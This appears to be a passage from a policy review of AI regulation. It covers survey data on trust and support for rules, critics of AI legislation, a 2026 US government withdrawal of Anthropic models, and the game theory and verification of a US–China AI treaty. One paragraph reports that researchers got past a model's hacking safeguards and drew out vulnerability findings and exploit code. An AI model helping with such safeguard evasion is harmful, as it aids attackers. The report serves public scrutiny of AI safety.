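Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment tested support for safety differently, by offering people innovation as an attractive alternative. Proposals to strengthen safety won 56% of the time and proposals to strengthen innovation 44%. These figures understate the preference, since both proposals had the same aim in about 43% of pairs. When the aims differed, people chose safety roughly 61% of the time. Careless answers probably narrowed the gap further, since 39% of respondents failed an attention check.

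A lead of about 61% to 39% is solid but far narrower than the majorities for safety standards in US polls, where the alternative is often no regulation. Both proposals in every pair were forms of regulation, so the result doesn't mean that 39% reject it. The split also suggests that a politician who promised rules designed to speed up AI would attract sizable support.

### How trust relates to support in AI surveys

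Zhang and Dafoe found that trust in various institutions did not predict support for developing AI. They measured support on a scale from −2 (strongly oppose) to 2 (strongly support). The regression coefficients for trust in companies, international bodies and the US government all fell between −0.03 and 0.02, and none was statistically distinguishable from zero. This was unexpected because in earlier research on genetically modified food and nanotechnology, people who trusted the institutions in charge were more accepting of the technology.

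The result is only loosely relevant to regulation. A person can support developing AI and also want strict rules for it, and 82% of respondents in the same survey agreed that AI or robots require careful management. The regression also used universities and nonprofits as its reference group, so its coefficients show how the other institutions compare with those. Zhang and Dafoe had not planned the analysis in advance and call it exploratory.

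In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg asked the more relevant question of whether AI requires regulation. On a 7-point scale, people with high trust in their government scored 0.12 points higher than people with low trust, after adjusting for age, education, perceived risk and other characteristics. The standard error was 0.079, so the true difference probably lies between −0.03 and 0.28. People who saw AI as a high risk scored 0.63 points higher than those who saw it as a low risk. Trust in government might therefore matter a little, but almost certainly less than perceived risk. The estimate pools seven countries, including China, and the relationship could differ in the United States.

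Trust in government was more clearly linked to the choice of regulator. The more people trusted government, the more strongly they preferred proposals from governments over those from technology firms. This fits the American polls in which people want rules but would rather have independent experts do the checking.

Bullock and colleagues report that people who trust the government more are also more supportive of restricting AI, which seems to contradict this. Their index combines trust in governments with the two questions about governments' power to regulate. Among people with the same level of trust in AI companies and in AI itself, those who scored one standard deviation higher on the index scored 0.23 standard deviations higher on support for slowing AI development (about a third of a point on a 7-point scale) and 0.20 higher on support for banning some advanced systems.

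Without that adjustment, the relationship disappears or reverses. When Bullock and colleagues used only the plain question about trust in governments, the adjusted coefficient for slowing AI was 0.09. The unadjusted correlation was −0.28, which means that people who trusted governments more were less supportive of a slowdown. Both numbers can be right because people who trust governments usually trust companies (a correlation of 0.68) and AI (0.62) as well, and those attitudes go with less support for slowing down. The pieces add up roughly as follows:

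0.09 + (0.68 × −0.21) + (0.62 × −0.38) ≈ −0.29

The coefficients are −0.21 for trust in companies and −0.38 for trust in AI. Trust in governments has a small positive link, but people who trust governments also tend to trust companies and AI, and those negative links outweigh it.

The best available explanation for why distrust and demand for rules go together is probably that Americans who distrust the government also tend to distrust the AI industry and its products. In 2023, that wider distrust was associated with wanting to slow AI down. Hetherington's effect may still operate, since among people equally suspicious of AI companies and AI, those with more trust in government are slightly more likely to support restrictions.

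Belief in the government's power to regulate may explain much of that difference. Removing the two questions about power from the index cut the coefficient for slowing AI from 0.23 to 0.09. Question format could account for some of the drop. One of the power questions and most of the restriction questions asked people to agree or disagree, so people who tend to agree with any statement would have inflated the link. The survey gives less support to the idea that trust matters more for costlier policies. The coefficient was no larger for bans than for a slowdown, although neither set of questions mentioned what the policy would cost.

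### Which results show cause

Lundgren and Tallberg's comparison of proposals is the only result here that comes from random assignment. A computer decided which proposals each person saw, so people who saw a safety proposal did not differ systematically from those who saw an innovation proposal. The difference in their choices must therefore come from the proposals, which means that a safety aim causes more people to choose a proposal. The experiment can't show whether trust has any effect, because nobody can assign people a level of trust at random.

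The other findings about trust in these studies are correlations. Adjusting for age, income or perceived risk rules out some other explanations, but not the kind of reverse causation that Daniele and colleagues describe. If distrust of the government makes AI seem more dangerous, adjusting for perceived risk also hides part of the effect of distrust. In Bullock and colleagues' results, the coefficient for a slowdown fell from 0.23 to 0.16 after they adjusted for perceived risk.

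Economists often address this problem with an instrument, an outside factor that affects regulation only by changing trust. Aghion and colleagues considered using the legal traditions that European colonizers brought to other countries, but rejected them because the colonizers also brought their beliefs. They describe their evidence as "consistent with, if not proving" an effect of distrust on regulation. They also studied a sudden change, the fall of communism. Between 1990 and 2000, distrust of civil servants in formerly communist countries rose by more than 12 percentage points relative to other developed countries. That is evidence about how dismantling state control affects trust, rather than how trust affects demand for control, and economies were collapsing at the same time, which could also have reduced trust.

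In experiments, Hetherington and Rudolph found it hard to change people's trust in government by giving them information. Reading about things the government had done well raised trust slightly among Democrats and not at all among Republicans.

Democrats lost much of their confidence in the government as an AI regulator after Trump returned to office. If trust in government were the main source of demand for AI rules, Democrats should now want fewer of them. They still want more than Republicans do, which suggests that trust does not strongly affect demand. To rule out a moderate effect, a pollster would need to have asked Democrats the same question about regulation before and after the election.

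## Why do some people who fear AI oppose legislation?

Some people who fear AI oppose laws to regulate it because they expect the government to abuse new powers, aim them at the wrong thing or keep them long after they stop being useful. This combination of views is uncommon. In the Annenberg survey, at most 17% of the people who expect AI to have a very negative effect on the country think the government has done enough or too much to regulate it. But the people who hold both views include some who have helped write federal AI policy, and their objections apply to almost any law Congress might pass.

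Dean Ball is the clearest example. His *Biography* describes him as the primary staff drafter of the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, he called himself "a regulation sceptic and techno-optimist" but said he still worries about how the AI revolution will turn out for people. The host, Wiblin, reports that Ball puts the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80% to 90%. Ball worries less about a rogue machine than about people gradually losing control.

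Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, fears both AI and the people who would control it. In his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, he took the risk of human extinction from AI seriously, but he also feared that efforts to make AI safe would put it in the hands of a single company or government.

Both men have supported some laws. Ball favors transparency requirements and whistleblower protections, and Buterin has backed legal liability for AI harms. People who fear AI and want no legislation are hard to find in print. These writers mostly oppose licensing, which would require a company to get the government's permission to train or release a model. The Brennan Center (2026), a civil-liberties institute, also accepts that AI poses serious risks to national security, but it called the Trump administration's attempt in June to control one company's models "chaotic."

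### The state as the greater danger

To license the training of powerful AI models, a government would need to know where the large clusters of AI chips are, who rents them and what the chips are used for, and it would need the legal power to shut projects down. It could use this information and power to watch its opponents or reserve the strongest models for itself. A company has no police or army, so anyone who fears AI because it could give a small group overwhelming power may reasonably fear the state more than a careless company.

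Recent events give this worry some basis. In Mounk's *Dean Ball on Who Should Control AI*, Ball discusses Anthropic's clash with the Pentagon over limits on how the military may use its models, and why AI's usefulness for mass domestic surveillance makes it so hard to govern. Federal policy also mixes safety testing with the security services' own interest in AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a June order that invites companies to show the government their most capable models before release. Three days later, a presidential memorandum told security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals." The memorandum says the agencies' systems must operate within the law, but the office that tests models for danger could still be part of the same government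 as the people who most want to use them.

One reply is that the security services can buy powerful models whether or not AI companies are regulated, and a law may be the only way to limit how the government uses them. Without regulation, a few executives whom voters can't remove also keep a great deal of power.

A licensing system would be more intrusive the more computers it had to cover. As long as the most powerful models need enormous data centers, inspectors can monitor only those. If dangerous models become cheap to train, inspectors would have to monitor far more computers, and this objection would become much stronger. It has little force against a law that only requires companies to publish their safety plans.

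### Rules that target the wrong thing

Any AI law has to describe what it covers, and the description can go out of date before the law takes effect. Ball gives the example of a compute threshold, which limits a law to models trained with more than a set amount of computation. As training methods improve, a small model can become more dangerous than the large ones lawmakers had in mind. The law would then burden some harmless systems and miss some dangerous ones.

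Definitions are even harder to write when the danger lies in the future. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, asks what a ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps build better AI, would prohibit. It might cover an engineer who uses a coding agent to improve a training program, or only an agent that runs its own experiments and picks the best results. Lorica thinks an AI catastrophe is fairly unlikely, but people who think it likely face the same problem, because a vague ban may not stop what they fear.

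The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, runs into this difficulty. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. The libertarian magazine *Reason* argued in November that the bill would criminalize today's AI. Supporters could answer that a ban has to take effect before superintelligence exists, so it must cover some less capable systems. That is a fair reason to list precursors, but it does not help a company determine whether a particular model would be banned. Casar has since called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress, which would make Lorica's question more pressing.

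Lawmakers can avoid some of these problems by regulating companies instead of models. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose that laws on the most advanced AI should cover large developers, whatever models they build. Ball suggests using research spending to identify large developers. Companies already track this spending carefully because it is tax-deductible, and they have more reason to overstate it than to hide it. Supervisors would examine a company's practices continuously, as bank examiners do, instead of approving each new product.

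This would reduce the need for officials to predict the technology, but they would still have to act on what they found. Examiners found problems at Silicon Valley Bank well before it collapsed in 2023 but did not get them fixed in time. Ball's objection is therefore a good reason to prefer one kind of law to another, but a weaker reason to have none, because officials who can't require companies to share information will have trouble learning enough to write better rules.

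### Rules that protect the biggest companies

Complying with regulation often costs a small company nearly as much as a large one. A safety review that costs $5 million would take half the revenue of a startup with $10 million in sales, but only 0.05% of the revenue of a company with $10 billion. Large companies also know the most about AI, so regulators turn to them for advice on what the rules should require. The resulting law could keep out competitors who might have built safer systems.

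Anthropic's plans show how easily a government could come to depend on the companies it oversees. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it was drafting a standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others for judging how serious a failure of a model's safeguards is, and hoped this would help form the basis of rules for the whole industry. It also promised staff to work alongside government evaluators and significant computing power for government tests. These plans could improve testing, since the companies have expertise and equipment that the government lacks, but they would also make it harder for officials to disagree with Anthropic.

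A law that applies only to large developers, as Ball and Ramakrishnan propose, would spare startups the cost of complying, but it would not stop large developers from lobbying for weak rules. However, companies can also influence policy without a law, often with less scrutiny. The Trump administration designed its voluntary testing program with AI developers and then kept the terms secret. Smaller companies and critics can at least read a public law and object to it.

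### Power for whoever holds office

A law that lets officials block dangerous models also lets them decide which models are dangerous. Someone who would trust one president with that choice has to consider how the next one might use it. In 2026 the Trump administration gave people with this worry a lot of evidence.

The episode began in April, when Anthropic announced that its new model Mythos was unusually good at hacking. R Street, a free-market think tank, writes that the president dropped a planned 90-day review of advanced models after industry leaders argued that it would slow American AI relative to China. The order he signed on June 2, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), set out a shorter, voluntary process:

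1. Government agencies develop classified tests of hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which systems are "covered frontier models."
2. Developers can ask the government whether a model they are building qualifies.
3. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners."
4. The government works with the developer to choose the partners who get early access.

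The order states that nothing in this process authorizes a mandatory licensing system. Heath (2026) nevertheless objected in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* that it relied on broad executive discretion and bypassed ordinary rulemaking, in which an agency publishes a draft and invites comments before a rule takes effect.

On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny both versions to all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it shut off access for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic complained that the order gave no details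 of the security concern.

Anthropic later said the order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. In Anthropic's own tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same code. If that is right, the government withdrew a product over something that anyone could already do with competing products, which would also support the complaint that officials target the wrong thing. But Anthropic ran these tests while it was trying to get its product back.

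In *Leviathan Waking* (2026), Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that officials had demanded the withdrawal of Fable before they imposed the controls, but that it was unclear which officials had done so, how specific they had been and why Anthropic had not complied. He compared the episode to a country with no drug regulator suddenly banning a medicine indefinitely after a few patients are hospitalized.

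The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day. By then the company had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged harmless programming requests more often. Bove (2026) described the outcome as a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

On June 26, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, without waiting for an order of its own. Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had cleared a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the program had become voluntary in name only, because every company had seen what happened to Anthropic. The center is a progressive organization and a frequent critic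 of Trump, but R Street also concluded that the administration had imposed a preclearance system even though its order disclaimed one.

The Center for American Progress describes hypothetical ways a president could abuse this power. The administration could name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election but not the Democratic National Committee, or delay one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested. The center concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but argues that outsiders would have trouble detecting such abuse.

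The government's secrecy makes that point hard to dismiss. Officials reportedly finished the testing framework by August 1, but *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) found it still unpublished on September 10. The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the documents in August and then sued for them, according to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026). In mid-September the government handed over 132 pages, which revealed the framework only "very partly," according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026).

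On October 30, the government refused to release the rest. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that officials withheld 30 records totaling 60 pages, including the seven-page framework itself. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that they did so despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), an October article in the legal publication Lawfare, lists things the public did not know, including which models the framework covers, who has access to it and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with other governments.

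The government has a reasonable case for keeping its hacking tests secret, since publishing them could help attackers. Its case seems weaker for withholding the framework's legal authority and the names of the trusted partners, both of which Protect Democracy had asked about.

The administration withdrew Anthropic's models without any new AI law. It used export controls, which govern the transfer of sensitive technology abroad, in a way that Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls unprecedented. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the law does not settle whether a company exports anything when its model answers a foreigner's question. People who already distrusted the government could take this as proof that it should not have more power over AI. But blocking legislation would not keep the power to withdraw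 models away from a president they distrust. It could leave the president using older laws that Congress wrote for other purposes, with fewer limits suited to AI.

Several critics of the June action drew that conclusion. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a fair and transparent process set by statute. A June article in Lawfare also called on Congress to set standards and a procedure. The Center for American Progress would give the president temporary power to restrict a model, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override.

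The center wants those limits to apply whichever legal authority a president uses, and for people who distrust the president, this may be the most important part of the proposal. Without that requirement, a licensing law would add to the powers a president already has. Even with it, a president willing to stretch export law might stretch the new law too. Courts could intervene, but many lawsuits take longer than the 18 days that the controls on Anthropic lasted.

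### Laws that outlive their usefulness

Ball told 80,000 Hours that his "big concern" was locking in a bad arrangement and causing the future that people were trying to avoid. Repealing a federal law takes a vote of both houses of Congress and usually the president's signature. Once a law is in force, it also has defenders, including the agency that enforces it and the companies that have already paid to comply. An executive order is much easier to undo. Trump rescinded President Biden's main AI order on his first day back in office, less than 15 months after Biden signed it.

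Biden's order also illustrates the reply, that a law that is hard to repeal protects good rules as well as bad ones. Supporters of AI safety lost the order at once because it was so easy to repeal, and the Congressional Research Service notes that some of the tasks in Trump's June order resemble ones in the order he had scrapped. Doing nothing can also become hard to reverse, as companies build businesses around unregulated models and gain more money to resist rules later.

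Delay is worth it if

(chance of a bad early law) × (cost of being stuck with it) > (chance of serious harm during the delay) × (harm an early law would prevent)

Nobody has reliable numbers for these quantities, but comparing them shows where people disagree. Ball assigns a high probability to superintelligence within 20 years, so a long delay is risky on his own view. He can still favor a short delay if he thinks policymakers will soon understand AI much better, or if he expects early laws to prevent little harm. Opponents who accept the race argument would also count losing a lead over rival countries among the harms of an early law.

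### Laws designed for people who distrust the government

Lawmakers can write rules that depend less on the good faith of federal officials. None of the usual designs meets all five objections.

| Design | What it answers | What it leaves standing |
|---|---|---|
| Liability for harm | State control, officials' lack of knowledge, and political discretion | Large companies can afford better lawyers and more insurance |
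| Transparency duties | State control and lack of knowledge | Officials can still use other powers arbitrarily |
| Independent auditors | Lack of knowledge and some political discretion | Companies may capture the auditors they pay |
| State laws | Dependence on one president, and some of the risk of lock-in | State officials may know even less about AI |
| Sunset clauses | Lock-in | Every other objection, for as long as the law lasts |

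**Liability** means that people harmed by an AI system can sue the company responsible. No official has to approve a model or predict how it might fail, because a court looks at the harm afterward. That makes liability attractive to people who distrust regulators, but it works poorly for the disasters that many of them fear most. A company can't pay more than it owns, so its expected bill is

p × min(H, A)

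where p is the chance of the harm, H is the size of the harm and A is the company's assets. If a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $10 trillion in damage, the expected damage is $10 billion. A company with $500 billion in assets would expect to pay at most $500 million, a twentieth of that. After an extinction, of course, there would be nobody to sue. *Radical Optionality* makes a broader version of this point, that markets handle the gravest AI risks badly because so much of the cost falls on outsiders.

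Ball's own plan, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), would have the government authorize and oversee **independent auditors**, private bodies that certify AI developers. Participation would be voluntary, and companies that took part would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model. Experts would make the technical judgments, as many Americans tell pollsters they want. Ball wrote the plan while he was a fellow at Fathom, which promotes such bodies.

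Dean Ball's plan reduces AI companies' liability in return for audits, so it is worthwhile only if the audits are strict. Certifiers that compete for customers could attract them by being lenient. The government is supposed to prevent that, but then officials regain some of the discretion the plan was meant to take from them. In *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'*, Leicht likes the overall vision but thinks it depends on companies developing AI in an open market. If the government moved the most important projects into secret programs, private certifiers might have little to inspect.

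California, New York and Illinois have already passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for the most advanced AI, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) expect how California carries out its law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, to affect AI policy well beyond the state. These laws give officials and the public information without requiring a license for each model, which is why a skeptic such as Ball can support transparency rules.

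State laws also keep one president from controlling all AI regulation, though a president can fight them. The law firm Orrick's *5 Things to Know About Trump’s AI Executive Order* (2025) explains that in December 2025 Trump directed the attorney general to challenge state AI laws in court and revived the idea of withholding federal funds from states that pass them. Congress could also override state laws with a weaker federal one.

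Sunset clauses, which make a law expire on a set date unless lawmakers renew it, have a mixed record. Congress let the 1994 federal assault weapons ban expire in 2004, but in 2006 it made permanent 14 of the 16 Patriot Act surveillance provisions that were up for renewal. A sunset clause works best against a law that has lost its supporters, and surveillance powers tend to keep their supporters inside the government. A sunset clause could also end a useful AI law if Congress is too divided to renew it.

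Courts offer a more direct check on political discretion. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that any system for licensing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, should include free-speech protections even though it is unclear whether weights count as speech. The Supreme Court set out such protections for film in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), which required censors to decide quickly and to go to court themselves if they wanted to ban a film. A similar rule for AI would have forced the Commerce Department to explain its concerns about Fable to a judge, though judges might defer to the government on national security.

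Buterin has suggested a way to prevent favoritism altogether. His *d/acc: one year later* (2025) describes AI chips that would stop working unless three international bodies approved them every week. The bodies could only approve all the chips together, so officials could not use the system to punish a critic or help a friend. But officials would still be able to shut down most of the world's advanced computing, and people who fear state power don't want them to have that ability.

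### What ordinary people say

The best evidence on ordinary people's reasons concerns a statement about AI risk rather than a law. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports a 2023 Rethink Priorities survey of 1,101 American adults from Prolific, an opt-in panel. Respondents were asked whether they agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war, and explained their answers in their own words. One researcher categorized the explanations of the 342 people who disagreed, and another reviewed the results. Some explanations fell into more than one category.

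| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems are more important | 36.0% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will keep AI under control | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of such harm | 5.0% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |
| AI has no physical body | 0.6% |

Distrust of government is not on the list. The researchers created a category for the argument about AI's lack of a body even though only two people made it, so they would probably have created one for distrust if it had come up often. One commenter they quote came close to expressing it, saying that the risk of extinction was overblown and that there was more danger in governments "using the tech on their own people."

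A few respondents disagreed for nearly the opposite reason. They worried less about extinction because they thought AI would not become a serious threat as long as somebody regulated it.

These results don't show that distrust is rare among people who fear AI and oppose laws. The statement mentions neither governments nor legislation, so respondents had little reason to bring them up. In most of the common explanations, respondents played down the danger, so many of them did not share the fear. Rethink Priorities also did not weight its opt-in sample.

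No later study seems to have asked a similar open question of people who consider AI dangerous but oppose a particular law. An ordinary poll would reach few such people. If a quarter of adults expected AI to have a very negative effect, and 17% of those thought the government had done enough or too much, a survey of 2,000 people would include only about 85 who held both views.

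## Why do some people who fear AI oppose a treaty?

Some people who fear AI oppose a treaty with China because they expect China to break it in secret and gain a lead that the United States could never close. Some also worry that any body strong enough to enforce the treaty would itself be dangerous. Some of the people who object to a deal with rivals still want closer agreement among allies.

According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Trump said in November that he and China's president, Xi Jinping, had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, though China's record of the meeting adds little detail. Cheating matters most if the guardrails turn out to include a limit on training.

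### The case against a deal with China

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an early and influential version of the case in *the free world must prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He fears new bioweapons, dictators whom nobody can overthrow and AI systems that their developers can't reliably control. He even thinks the United States may need to stop for six months at a critical moment to make its systems safer. But he calls the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful," for these reasons:

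1. Superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. Aschenbrenner compares a lead of one to three years with the technological gap between the US-led coalition and Iraq in 1991, when the coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. He thinks a lead of a few months might be enough.
2. A government that takes AI seriously enough to want a treaty will also understand how much it could win by breaking one.
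3. Each side would therefore be tempted to start a secret crash program, and would fear that the other had already done so.
4. The honest side could fall permanently behind before it found out.

Aschenbrenner argues that nuclear arms control could tolerate some cheating because the superpowers each kept thousands of warheads, so a few hidden ones changed little. If both had given up all their warheads, a cheater with a handful could have dominated the other. He thinks an AI treaty would resemble the second situation.

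Aschenbrenner also opposes a treaty for safety reasons. A country that is two years ahead can use some of that time to make AI safe, while a country that is two months ahead has to keep racing. If a treaty let China catch up, he would expect both sides to take more risks afterward. He opposes a treaty between equals, but he would offer China a deal once the United States was clearly going to win, with a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in China's affairs.

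China may never accept the deal Aschenbrenner has in mind. Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will refuse any agreement that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States should threaten to restrict trade to get a mutual one. If they are right, Aschenbrenner's offer would succeed only after the kind of race he considers most dangerous.

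The National Institute for Public Policy, a defense think tank, argues that China wants AI arms control because it "intends to cheat" (NIPP, 2026). It says American companies would obey a treaty because US courts would enforce it, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. The point about the two legal systems is reasonable, but it doesn't establish what China intends. It also leaves out that an American government might cheat, which Chinese officials would have to consider.

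Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, shares some of Aschenbrenner's premises but reaches a milder conclusion. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable," partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build it first. He still wants AI companies to slow down, and he wants the United States to seek safety coordination with China while keeping its export controls. In his earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he warned governments to take seriously "the challenges of verifying compliance." In December, *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reported that Amodei would support a verifiable global pause that included China, so his main objection is to a pause that China could ignore.

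David Manheim worries about superintelligence and does not oppose agreements, but he also expects any treaty to be vulnerable because the gain from breaking it would be "tremendous." In *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks* (2026), he proposes that countries publicly agree to punish a cheater by more than it gained. That could deter a country that hopes for a modest advantage, but it would do less against the danger Aschenbrenner describes, because nobody could punish a country that had already won. For that case, Manheim hopes the agreement would also show a future superintelligence what ought to be done about the cheating that created it.

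### How much trust does a treaty need?

A simple game shows where these people disagree. Suppose the home country and another country each choose whether to restrain AI development or race. The numbers below are invented and show how good each outcome is for the home country.

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Home country restrains | 10 | −10 |
| Home country races | 5 | 0 |

Let p be expected compliance, the chance that the rival keeps the agreement. On average the home country gets

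restraint: 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

racing: 5p

Restraint is better than racing if the rival has more than a 2/3 chance of complying. A country that thinks its rival has a 50% chance of complying should race, even though it likes mutual restraint best.

**Verification** lets the home country accept a treaty with much less trust, even if it trusts its rival no more than before. If inspectors catch a cheating rival in time in 80% of cases, and the home country then resumes racing and gets 0 instead of −10, it loses an average of only 2 when the rival cheats. Restraint then yields an average of 10p − 2(1 − p), or 12p − 2, which is better than the 5p from racing as long as p is above 2/7, or about 29%.

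Aschenbrenner believes the prize for racing alone is far larger than 5. If it is 12 and there is no verification, restraint would be the better choice only if p were above 1.25, which is impossible because p is a probability. Even if the rival were certain to comply, the home country would do better by racing. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches the same result with a formula in which a country's security is its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's, so a country that pauses alone becomes less secure. The formula has no term for a disaster that hurts both countries, so under it, neither country has a reason to stop.

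The answer reverses if racing is certain to end in disaster. If everyone gets −10 whenever anyone races, the home country loses nothing by restraining itself, and restraint is better at any p above zero.

Most people who fear AI are somewhere between these extremes. Let q be the chance that a race ends in a catastrophe worth −10 to everyone, whoever is racing, and keep the prize of 12 for a country that races alone and avoids one. Without verification, restraint is better if

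p > 10(1 − q) / (8 + 12q)

| Chance that racing ends in catastrophe (q) | Trust needed for restraint (p) |
|---|---|
| 5% | No level is enough |
| 10% | 98% |
| 15% | 87% |
| 25% | 68% |
| 50% | 36% |
| 100% | Anything above zero |

In these figures, a catastrophe is no worse than losing to the rival. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is ten times worse (−100) would accept a treaty at 73% trust even if the chance of catastrophe were only 5%.

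Two people who distrust China equally may still disagree about a treaty because they differ on whether their own side could build superintelligence safely, or on whether anyone could detect cheating in time. Amodei is fairly hopeful about safety. He writes that "with the right choices," developers can make the risks very small, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely.

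Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, analyze a more detailed version of the game, in which one country is ahead and neither knows whether superintelligence is possible. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and vary how severe the catastrophe would be. If it is severe enough, each country prefers to pause regardless of what the other does. If it is less severe, both may want a pause but fear being the only one to stop, or the leader may pause while the other country tries to overtake it. The incentive to race is strongest when the two countries are nearly level.

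Two of the seven researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, but the paper describes the room for a moratorium as limited at present. It predicts that this room will grow as more people come to see losing control of AI as very harmful.

### Would a government that understood the danger cheat?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), think the race is closer to the bottom row of the table. They believe anyone who builds superintelligence with methods like today's will cause human extinction. In *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, part of the online companion to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that a government that understood this would have no reason to cheat. Its leaders would want a treaty to work "out of fear for their own lives."

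Some treaty supporters say that people who expect cheating are imagining that AI has a 95% chance of bringing great power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. They concede that some government might be reckless enough to take those odds. Their disagreement with Aschenbrenner is therefore mostly about how dangerous AI is, and only partly about the Chinese government.

This reply works only if the leaders of every major power believe it. If one of them wrongly believed that superintelligence was controllable, that would be enough to make them cheat. The evidence on China is mixed. The Communist Party's theory journal warned in November that AI could threaten human survival. But jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese AI companies take human-level AI seriously and superintelligence much less so. jacquesthibs also notes that some of the companies' leaders speak openly about having AI improve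 itself.

Yudkowsky and Soares want monitoring, and they accept that countries in the treaty might have to use military force against one that refused to comply. They cite the American strike on Iran's nuclear program in June 2025 as a precedent. That strike is a poor guide to what would happen if China or the United States broke the treaty, because both have nuclear weapons. The realistic penalty for either may be that everyone else resumes the AI race.

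Four researchers at MIRI have written a draft treaty on this basis. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China, which would be the first members of its executive council. Its main rules are:

- **Training limits.** Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model. Runs above 10²² operations need approval and monitoring.
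- **Chip monitoring.** Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s must keep the chips in a monitored facility. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of computing power, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.
- **Research limits.** Governments ban research that leads toward superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify.
- **Enforcement.** The coalition responds to violations with diplomacy and sanctions first, and can go on to disrupt a dangerous project.

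The ban would last until researchers could make superintelligence safe, which might take decades. Scher and colleagues admit that it would mean giving up useful AI, ending the American lead and risking the exposure of sensitive information to inspectors. They also acknowledge that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to sign a treaty.

### Could inspectors find a hidden data center?

Under such a treaty, inspectors would have to monitor known chips, track new ones and find any that a government has hidden. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) reviewed eight sets of proposals and concluded that the search for hidden chips is the most likely of these tasks to fail. Both work at the Existential Risk Observatory, which warns about human extinction, so they have no obvious reason to make a treaty look unworkable.

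**Watching known chips** is the easiest of the three. Inspectors could install cameras, measure a data center's power use and network traffic, and repeat parts of a declared training run to see whether they get the same result. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) rates joint monitoring of everything that enters or leaves a data center as highly feasible within two years, citing similar monitoring under the START nuclear treaty. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) suggests borrowing the International Atomic Energy Agency's practice of checking a building's design, so that nobody can add a secret room full of chips. If inspectors were still in doubt after these checks, they could cut the data center's power.

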